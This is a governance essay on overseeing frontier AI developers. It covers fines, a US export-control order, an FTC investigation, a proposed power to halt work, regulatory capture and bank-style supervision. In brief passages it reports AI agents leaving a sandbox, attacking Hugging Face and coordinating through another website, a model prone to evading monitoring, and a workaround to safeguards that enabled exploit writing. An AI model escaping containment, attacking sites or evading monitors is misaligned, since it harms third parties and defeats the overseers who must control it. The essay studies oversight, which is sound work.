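These sums are small for the companies involved. Northwick, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue, would face a penalty of at most $1 million (0.05% of its revenue) for a single violation in California and a fine of at most $60 million (3%) in the EU. A company could commit several violations at once, and a court's finding that it had misled the public might hurt it more than the penalty, especially if it was about to sell shares. Still, a developer that expected to gain months on its rivals by breaking a rule would have little financial reason to obey.

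Enforcement also depends heavily on one official in each state, because only the attorney general can enforce California's law, and New York's gives people harmed by a violation no right to sue under it. Neither state is known to have penalised anyone. New York's law is not yet in force, and a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident.

### The June 2026 export-control order

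The US government had no AI safety law under which it could withdraw a model, so it used export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States.

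The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it did so late the same day.

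On 26 June, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the controls on both models four days later, after a review with the company. The restrictions had lasted eighteen days.

The government initially published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that orders sent by letter are common for shipments of chips to China, but that one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Lawyers later learned that the department had cited its authority over emerging technologies and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of named countries, including China and Russia.

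Mayer Brown found the reasoning novel. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. In July, a senior official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

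This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping the use of a frontier model, and it happened within a day. But other providers could not tell from the order how weak a safeguard had to be before the department would act, or what repairs would satisfy it. The order probably influenced them anyway, because providers are more likely to agree to requests from an agency that has just shut down a competitor's models. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models only to a small group of partners.

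### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

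Under consumer protection law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. If a company assured customers that its agents could not leave a test environment while its staff knew otherwise, the FTC could use the deception test. A company that had promised nothing would be less exposed to enforcement, so relying on this test alone could encourage companies to say less about safety. The unfairness test does not require a promise, but the FTC would have to show that harm was at least likely, which is difficult for a catastrophe that has never happened.

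The two American cases differ most in procedure. The table also includes the EU's process for fines.

| | Commerce Department's order | FTC investigation | EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Almost none; Anthropic disabled the models the same day | Companies receive demands before the FTC decides whether to bring a case | Preliminary findings before any decision |
| Reasons | Not public at first; later known to cite national security powers | Demands must describe the conduct under investigation | The findings, plus access to the file |
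| Published standards | None for how safe a model must be | General tests of deception and unfairness, with no rules specific to frontier AI | The AI Act, with a Code of Practice |
| Appeal | Limited; export-control law excludes the usual route for challenging agencies in court | A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and only a court can enforce it | Full review by the Court of Justice |

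The FTC's procedure gives companies more protection but would be far too slow in an emergency. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates that order. The Commerce Department acted quickly but gave Anthropic few of these protections. Neither agency had received regular safety reports from the companies under the law it used. The department acted on a competitor's or customer's warning, and the FTC had to begin by asking for documents.

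### The argument for a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an outsider who can only warn does not control a decision. By their definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. These people must also answer for failing to use their power. In frontier AI, they argue, companies can build systems and evaluators can check them to some extent, but nothing connects either ability to an outside authority that can stop an action.

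One proposal would turn embedded evaluators into supervisors. The team would have the same access as employees and get its money from a common fund. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

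The power would cover only a short, published list of actions. The paper's examples are starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). According to the paper, the power would probably need legislation eventually.

The OpenAI incident shows what such a list might change. A supervisor relying on judgement might have missed the significance of an agent reaching the internet in late May, as OpenAI's own staff did. A rule that halted tests whenever an agent left its sandbox could have paused them about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, without anyone having to recognise how serious the problem was. The rule would have worked only if someone had told the supervisor in May and nobody had dismissed the episode as too minor to count.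 Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a rule moves discretion to the people who define and verify the trigger, rather than removing it.

An oversight body can have the powers it needs and still not use them in time. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank also used their powers too late. An AI supervisor would face the same temptation to wait for more evidence, and would also have no agreed way to measure the risk.

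### What could go wrong

A supervisor could stop something harmless. Anthropic described the weaknesses behind the June order as minor and common to other models. If that was right, customers around the world lost two models for over two weeks with little gain in safety. The order may have prevented serious attacks if the government was right, but outsiders cannot tell because they have not seen the evidence. The exemption for trusted partners suggests that the order also harmed security, since the partners who regained access to Mythos 5 included organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

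A mistaken order to stop usually does less harm before a model is released than after. A week's delay to a training run or internal test mainly affects the company, while disabling a released model also affects everyone who relies on it. An early order can also prevent harm that a later one cannot. For example, a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. This supports giving a supervisor power over training and internal use, where the EU's authority is least certain.

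Governments could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Just Security reports speculation that the June order singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. This does not show the motive was political, but the government's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel. An independent body would be further from politicians than a cabinet department, though someone would still have to appoint its members. It would help to publish the triggers for a stop, give reasons in writing, allow a fast appeal, and end any stop automatically unless the supervisor justified it again within a few days.

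Companies might also tell less to a supervisor that could halt their work. Engineers who now speak fairly freely to METR might call a lawyer first if their answer could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks have the same incentive to withhold information, but the law gives examiners access to their records. A supervisor with the power to halt work therefore also needs a legal right to information and penalties for misleading answers. The EU has both, but a contract could provide them only as far as the company agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company could also negotiate triggers so narrow that the power never applied.

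These dangers are a reason to make the power narrow and temporary rather than to withhold it. Serious harm can happen before any fine can be imposed, and a public warning may not reach anyone with authority in time. Without such a power, officials may have to improvise in an emergency, as they did in June with a law written for exports.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would count a power to stop as real only after someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. A drill could show whether staff would obey an outsider's order to stop when a release was only days away. It could also show whether the company was technically able to contain its agents. OpenAI's first attempt in July failed within days.

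## How providers can cooperate with oversight, and how cooperation fails

Even an overseer with the power to stop a company's work depends on the company's staff for much of what it learns. Staff who have done nothing wrong may still be reluctant to answer questions, because an honest answer can become evidence against their employer. In August 2026 OpenAI replied to questions from Greg Casar, a member of Congress, about the security incidents it had disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, then cited the reply as proof of "significant security errors" at the company (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Casar had good reason to want the logs, since nobody could check OpenAI's account without them, but lawyers who read this exchange might advise other companies to admit less.

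Companies also worry that secrets they share with an overseer will reach competitors through a security breach, a court case or an employee who changes jobs. Unclear rules make companies even more reluctant to share information. If a company doesn't know how officials will interpret "materially increased" risk, it may, by reporting a borderline case, confess to a violation it could have plausibly denied.

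Mutual suspicion leaves both sides worse off. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes two pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) that the law required. The change cut pollution further and cost much less. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court, which delayed modernising its plant for several years. The firm finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could.

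### The enforcement game

Scholz used these cases to build a simple game between a firm and an agency. The figures below are yearly. Those for mutual cooperation and mutual conflict are rough estimates from the two cases, and the other two are hypothetical.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
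| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes another 25 tons of pollution by being strict, whatever the other side does. If they meet only once, each side therefore has a reason to choose conflict, although both would do better if both cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

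The result can change if the firm and the agency deal with each other repeatedly and the agency plays "tit for tat". The agency is flexible in the first year, and in each later year it is flexible if the firm complied the year before and strict if the firm evaded. The firm's choice then depends on *w*, the value it places today on a dollar it will pay or save next year. Scholz calculates *w* by multiplying the ordinary discount for waiting by the probability of another round.

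A firm that always complies pays 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² and so on, or 2/(1 − *w*) million dollars in total. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first year and $3 million in every later year, for a total of 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*) million. Complying is cheaper when *w* is above 0.5. Scholz estimates that *w* is about 0.8 for a typical firm, which would pay $10 million if it always complied, about $11.7 million if it evaded every other year, and $13 million if it always evaded. The same threshold of 0.5 applies to a firm that has already cheated and must decide whether to accept a year of strict enforcement to regain the agency's trust.

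AI companies may fall below this threshold because they are less sure that the game will continue. Suppose a provider discounts the future like Scholz's typical firm but sees only a 60% chance that the same overseer will have the same powers next year. Its *w* is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it does slightly better by evading. A six-week evaluation therefore gives a company less reason to cooperate than a continuing relationship would. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI plan for 2027 should help. A company that expects one breakthrough to decide the race would also care little about later rounds.

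Scholz assumes that each side knows by the end of a round what the other did. This assumption often fails in AI, because an overseer may never discover an evasion and so cannot respond to it. Firms also can't be sure that good behaviour will protect them. Scholz notes that after a well-publicised catastrophe, agencies under public pressure tend to crack down on every firm, including those that cooperated. A provider that had been open with officials might reasonably fear this after a competitor's accident.

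### From persuasion to punishment and back

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this idea into a general strategy in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most regulation should happen, officials explain the rules and persuade firms to follow them. If a firm refuses, officials move up to a warning letter, then to fines and criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, they move back down.

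Persuasion comes first because it costs little, and because treating a willing firm like a criminal can make it resentful and less willing to cooperate. But persuasion works partly because firms know that punishment can follow. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always break it, and the other 75% would obey only if they believed the government would punish the 5%. These figures are an official's impression, not a measurement, but they explain why a regulator needs both persuasion and punishment.

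The EU has followed the lower part of this pyramid fairly closely. When the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the Commission said its AI Office would spend the first year working with companies that had signed the Code of Practice, and would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal demands that month. The patient start had a drawback, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission could have fined anyone. It is not yet clear whether the Office will relax again when a company cooperates.

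American authorities have fewer steps available. California's emergency office can do little between receiving a report and the attorney general going to court, and the Commerce Department's first known move against Anthropic's models led to their withdrawal within hours. A private evaluator can persuade and criticise but cannot threaten anything stronger. For actions whose harm nobody could reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a fixed rule agreed in advance is also safer than starting with persuasion.

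Regulators can also reward compliance. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) models a regulator that rewards a strong compliance record and firms that can obey the rules, break them or leave the industry. In this model, the largest possible penalty is not always the best one. But rewarding a clean record could discourage companies from admitting violations, because they could lose the reward. An AI overseer that promised fewer inspections to well-behaved providers would need to count a prompt admission in a provider's favour.

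### When it pays to report a violation

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) models when a firm will report its own violation. If *p* is the probability that the authorities discover the violation and *F* is the fine they then impose, a firm that stays silent pays *pF* on average. A firm that reports pays a fine *r*, which is smaller than *F* but certain. A firm that cares only about money reports when *r* is less than *pF*.

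If a firm that hides a violation has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, it expects to pay 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average. It will therefore report the violation if the fine for doing so is below $2 million. A fine of $1.9 million would be an 81% discount, but it would hardly encourage violations, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule would expect to pay about $2 million whether or not it confessed. This partly answers the worry that immunity like that in aviation makes people careless. A reduced fine can reward confession while keeping most of the deterrent, whereas full immunity would remove the fine for any firm that planned to confess. The regulator also spends less on investigations when firms report their own violations.

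Bad publicity weakens the firm's incentive to report. Suppose lost customers and investors cost the firm a further amount, *R*, whenever a violation becomes public. Reporting then costs *r* + *R*, and staying silent costs *p*(*F* + *R*) on average, so the firm reports only if *r* is less than *pF* − (1 − *p*)*R*.

| Situation (*F* = $10 million; *p* = 0.2 unless stated) | Reporting pays if the reduced fine is below |
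|---|---|
| No reputational cost | $2 million |
| Publicity costs $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Publicity costs $2.5 million | Zero |
| Publicity costs $5 million | No fine is low enough; reporting costs $2 million more than silence even with full immunity |
| Publicity costs $5 million, but reports stay confidential | $3 million |
| Publicity costs $5 million, and the chance of discovery is 50% | $2.5 million |

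For a large AI company, reputation probably matters far more than fines. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. At a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $200,000, and a company would rather stay silent if it expected a public report to cost it more than $250,000. This is the best argument for keeping the first report confidential, as California and New York do. Another solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to make discovery more likely. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers can do that without changing the fines.

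The calculation treats a company as one person who knows what happened. It also leaves out the fact that some firms comply because they think they should.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report violations under this programme if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work best when firms also face a visible threat of enforcement.

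Two later studies by the same researchers examined whether reporting violations led to better conduct. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, and the improvement suggests that the reduced scrutiny was justified. But *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that firms were more likely to keep such promises under heavy surveillance, and that firms with poor records were much less likely to keep them.

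These results are a useful guide to the direction of the effects an AI overseer might see, but not to their size. Environmental inspectors visit thousands of sites and know how to recognize a leak, while AI overseers watch a handful of companies and are still learning what to look for.

### What a cooperative provider does

A provider can tell an overseer about an odd event before it knows the cause, and label the notice as provisional. OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had become aware that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. The researchers' work suggested that the company had known by June and had cut off the agents' access. OpenAI's staff may not have thought the episode important,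 but by September the company's silence looked like concealment.

**Providers should disclose doubts and bad results.** Doing so can hurt them at first. OpenAI acknowledged that its Astra model would be harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring, and Blumenthal asked in a letter why the company had released it anyway. But the admission let a legislator question the decision itself rather than spend months establishing the facts. When Anthropic left its doubts about the speed of its research out of a public report, METR drew attention to them in a later review. Shortcomings are easiest to admit while an overseer is still lenient. For example, a signatory that told the AI Office in late 2025 which parts of the Code it had not yet carried out had little to fear.

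**Providers should name a contact and a way to bypass that person.** Transluce takes disagreements first to a contact at OpenAI, but it can go directly to the board's safety committee if that is not enough. Oversight bodies need this second route because the contact may be the source of the problem. The contact may also leave, so a provider should have at least two people who know the work. METR lost its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation when OpenAI dismissed him.

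Providers should answer oversight bodies in writing. The cooperative firm in Scholz's account sent the agency formal letters about its progress, but officials would discuss the plan only unofficially, by phone. If the officials had changed their minds, the firm could not have proved that they had agreed. A written answer should also say what the company is withholding, why, and who may see it. OpenAI's reply to Casar cited a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, none of which could replace the logs. If the logs were too sensitive to publish, the company could have offered to show them to congressional staff in confidence.

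Providers can publish a record of how they responded to a reviewer's recommendations. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could make its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, dangerous by training them further. OpenAI then published a list of which recommendations it had applied and why, so readers could see what the review had changed. But according to METR (2025), OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft that showed how OpenAI had followed up on one of the recommendations, because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR removed the comparison and told readers that it had done so.

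A company's claim to have fixed a problem also needs checking. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested a past version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its live systems, and that METR had not evaluated this claim. A shared list could show whether the company had fixed each weakness and whether anyone outside had confirmed the repair.

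Providers can let staff speak to overseers directly. The people who use a procedure know whether it works, whereas managers tend to describe how it should work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* tells employees to speak up if they see a serious safety risk, and since April 2024 they have been able to use an anonymous telephone line. OpenAI says the policy bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Employees cannot rely on that right when they talk to METR or Apollo Research, which are not government agencies.

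**A provider that thinks an overseer has exceeded its powers can challenge the demand openly in court** instead of answering slowly or vaguely. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple had already handed over data it held from the man's online backups, but it publicly refused to write the software and asked the court to cancel the order. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its demand, so the case never produced a final ruling. Even so, Apple had made public what it would and would not do, and on what legal grounds. Litigation can also be a way to stall, as in Scholz's second case. A provider can show good faith by complying with the parts of a demand it accepts while a judge considers the rest.

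### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows that a company and its staff can disagree about what cooperation with oversight allows. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. The researchers published a four-page letter a week later, and OpenAI responded the next day.

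OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not publicly described the conduct. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

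The researchers each describe a different reason for the dismissals. Korbak says that OpenAI cited "the way I communicated with METR", verbally and never in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The Information published an article in September about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and the three deny leaking those concerns to the publication.

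According to EconoTimes's summary of a follow-up report in the Journal on 22 October, OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

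Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential information while doing work the company had asked for. Disappearing messages would be a legitimate concern for any company. In 2021 JPMorgan paid financial regulators $200 million in penalties because its staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal devices without keeping records. But OpenAI has not said which rules the three broke or how, so neither outsiders nor current employees can tell whether it enforced a clear policy or punished people for being too frank with an evaluator. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may say as little as possible to METR, even if OpenAI never intended that.

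The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit outside assessors. In November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, so its work with METR continued. It gave narrower access than its chief executive had promised, but nobody has shown that the dismissals were the cause.

Better rules on contact with evaluators could prevent much of this kind of dispute:

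- The company lists in writing what its contacts may share without asking. Anything within the scope of the assessment is allowed unless it appears on a short list of exceptions.
- Staff and evaluators use an approved channel, and each side keeps its own copy of the messages. The company can then investigate a leak, and it cannot later misdescribe what its staff said.
- Any employee may approach the evaluator privately about a safety problem.
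- If the company believes that a contact has shared too much, it tells the person in writing which rule they broke. It may suspend their access at once, but a board committee that does not answer to the managers involved reviews the case before any dismissal.
- The company tells the evaluator when it removes a contact, and the evaluator may publish that fact.

OpenAI's November protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors clarify what evaluators may do with a conversation and how they can appeal against the company's decisions. An employee whom the company accuses of saying too much needs a different kind of protection, so the review before dismissal matters most.

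These rules would not have settled everything in October. Wang says her case concerned an executive's email rather than an evaluator. Someone could also use a private channel to leak trade secrets to a competitor, so the company would need some way to investigate serious leaks. The board committee could examine the messages for this purpose while keeping the names of people who had raised safety concerns from managers.

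### When cooperation turns into capture

An overseer can also become too cooperative. In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff. They said that people were afraid to contradict their bosses and that seeking consensus weakened every criticism. Examiners also deferred too much to the banks, and one employee reported seeing this regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and ask difficult questions.

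In October 2011 the New York Fed hired the lawyer Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften this finding, she refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

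Some of the recordings concern a deal that helped a Spanish bank appear better capitalised. The senior supervisor at Goldman called it "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman, one of Segarra's colleagues suggested reassuring the firm that their questions were not a criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals. Scholz's game shows why this was tempting. An examiner needs the firm to volunteer information, and the firm may disclose less after a hard question. But an agency that never becomes strict is no longer playing tit for tat, and the firm can exploit it without being punished.

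The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. The recordings also come from one participant in the dispute, but Beim's report makes them more credible because he had described the same habits two years before Segarra arrived.

The New York Fed's examiners did not need bribes to behave this way. They saw the same bankers every week and relied on them to explain complicated transactions. METR's ties to the companies it evaluates create similar pressure, and an AI company can also end its contract with an evaluator it dislikes.

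### Safeguards against capture and what they cost

Overseers can regularly move their staff from one company to another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, limits how long an inspector may stay at one power plant. A newcomer has no friendships to protect and no earlier judgement to defend, but lacks the knowledge their predecessor had built up. Both effects appeared when a new team took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in 2021. The team quickly noticed serious weaknesses but took a year to downgrade the bank.

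Rotating evaluators between companies is harder in AI because only a few companies develop frontier models. An evaluator who finished a rotation at Anthropic would probably go next to one of its closest competitors, knowing Anthropic's methods. Companies might respond by sharing less with all evaluators. An overseer could instead keep a small permanent team at each company and have a colleague from outside the team challenge its conclusions before publication. This preserves more knowledge of the company but leaves the permanent staff less independent of it.

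Cooling-off periods stop an overseer's staff from going straight to work for a company they have judged. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. Without such a rule, an examiner might go easy on a future employer. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi looked for signs of this in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more regulators moved to private jobs in periods of intense enforcement, which does not fit the idea that banks reward lenient officials. Strict enforcement may instead make knowledge of the rules more valuable to employers.

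That finding weakens the case for very long cooling-off periods, which are a particular problem in AI. A specialist who spent two years away from frontier models would return with outdated knowledge, and many would refuse the overseer's job on those terms, especially as companies pay far more. Paying staff during a one-year wait would help, though a small nonprofit might struggle to afford it. Rules are also needed for evaluators who have just left a company, since they may end up judging former colleagues or their own work.

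Third-party scrutiny adds a reviewer who has no relationship with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the right to sue when the regulator fails to act. In AI, a second evaluator could re-examine a sample of the first one's work, or an overseer could study the same question at several companies at once, which would make it easier to notice if one were treated unusually gently. The reviewer must be separate from the overseer it reviews, unlike the Federal Reserve Board staff who graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision while taking part in its decisions.

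Outside reviewers need skill and access to confidential evidence. The few people who have the skill often work for the companies or for the evaluators already inside them, and each new reader of a company's secrets increases the risk of a leak. A public interest group may also come to depend on access, or may gain more attention from conflict than from a fair agreement. Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work has much smaller drawbacks. It lets outsiders notice when an evaluator has stopped asking for access or a company has started refusing it, without showing them any secrets.

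## Proposals for a financial-style supervisor for AI

In the United States, no organisation that examines AI companies from the inside can order them to change. Several proposals would fill this gap by copying financial regulation. Some would give public officials the powers of bank examiners. Others would let the AI industry write its own binding rules under a government agency's supervision, as American securities brokers do. Researchers have also suggested regulating whole companies instead of individual models, and monitoring risks that build up at several companies at once.

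### Public supervisors with discretion

Bank examiners can ask for information without opening an investigation, and they have some freedom in how they respond to what they learn. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, calls this combination "supervision" and recommends it for AI.

Discretion is risky because officials can use it arbitrarily or go easy on firms they like. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision can achieve it.

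Wills believes that the leading AI developers meet all three. AI changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The most serious risks are also still speculative, so strict rules might hold back useful products without preventing any harm. A supervisor could learn how the companies work, start with informal advice and become stricter if evidence of danger appeared.

The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that fixed rules are not enough. California's official compared the event with a legal definition and concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. A supervisor could have asked for the records anyway. It is harder to show that supervision would work, because a government examiner might have misjudged the warning signs in May just as OpenAI's staff did.

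Under Wills's plan, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports. Supervisors could ask for more, read internal documents, interview staff at any level and observe meetings, so they would also learn about unreleased models. At first, they might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

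Wills acknowledges several drawbacks besides capture. Companies may not know how to comply when so much depends on an official's judgement. Hackers may target the supervisor for the secrets it holds, and politicians may add new tasks that distract it from the gravest risks.

Michael Bennett builds on Wills's work by asking how closely supervisors should watch each company. He recommends "dedicated continuous supervision", in which each company would have its own team of supervisors who get to know its systems, managers and habits. The team would receive information continuously through frequent reports, automatic data feeds and regular meetings, and would occasionally examine one subject in depth. In banking, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups in 2014.

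A team supervising an AI company would mostly judge how well the company manages its own risks, but it might also try to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. The team would not necessarily need to be based at the company, since British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

Supervision this close is expensive, and Bennett finds the full version only in finance and nuclear power. Accidents in both can do severe damage, and both have few enough sites or firms to watch closely. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, and the Fed applies its fullest supervision to eight banking groups. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so the cost of supervising them this way would be manageable.

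Bennett admits that nuclear power and finance may have acquired this kind of supervision for political reasons, in which case their example proves little about AI. His argument about timing is stronger because it doesn't rely on those industries. Scheduled inspections can miss a danger that develops quickly between visits, and AI companies can start using a powerful new model internally at any time. Northwick, the invented company, used its model for three months before it had to tell anyone.

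Bennett also expects supervisors would rarely need to see training algorithms, which companies guard closely. This may be too optimistic. When METR assessed the speed of research at Anthropic, it needed data on the main stages of training, and the company redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A supervisor needs a rule for deciding which companies to watch. Wills suggests computing power as a natural starting point, and the EU, California and New York already use it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for basing the law on the company instead.

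They point out that the computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

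Computing power is also hard to count. Officials would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the power a company used to generate training data. They might also need a rule for a new model that took little computing power to train but whose design came from an earlier model that took much more. If states set different rules, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

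Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a law that covers any company that spent more than a set amount, for example $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending at this level changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for legislators to understand, and the threshold exempts start-ups. A law that applied instead to any model that showed dangerous behaviour would give companies a reason not to look for it.

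Proponents of a financial-style supervisor for AI compare banks with drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve each product separately. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through bad management. Frontier AI is more like banking because its safety depends on how the company monitors its models, protects them from theft and checks its own employees.

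Some risks also come from combining models. A company might have one model that is a capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A regulator that approved each model separately could miss the danger of using them together.

California and New York have partly adopted this approach by adding a revenue threshold to their computing-power threshold. Spending would be a better test than revenue, because a company could spend billions on a powerful model, use it only internally and sell nothing.

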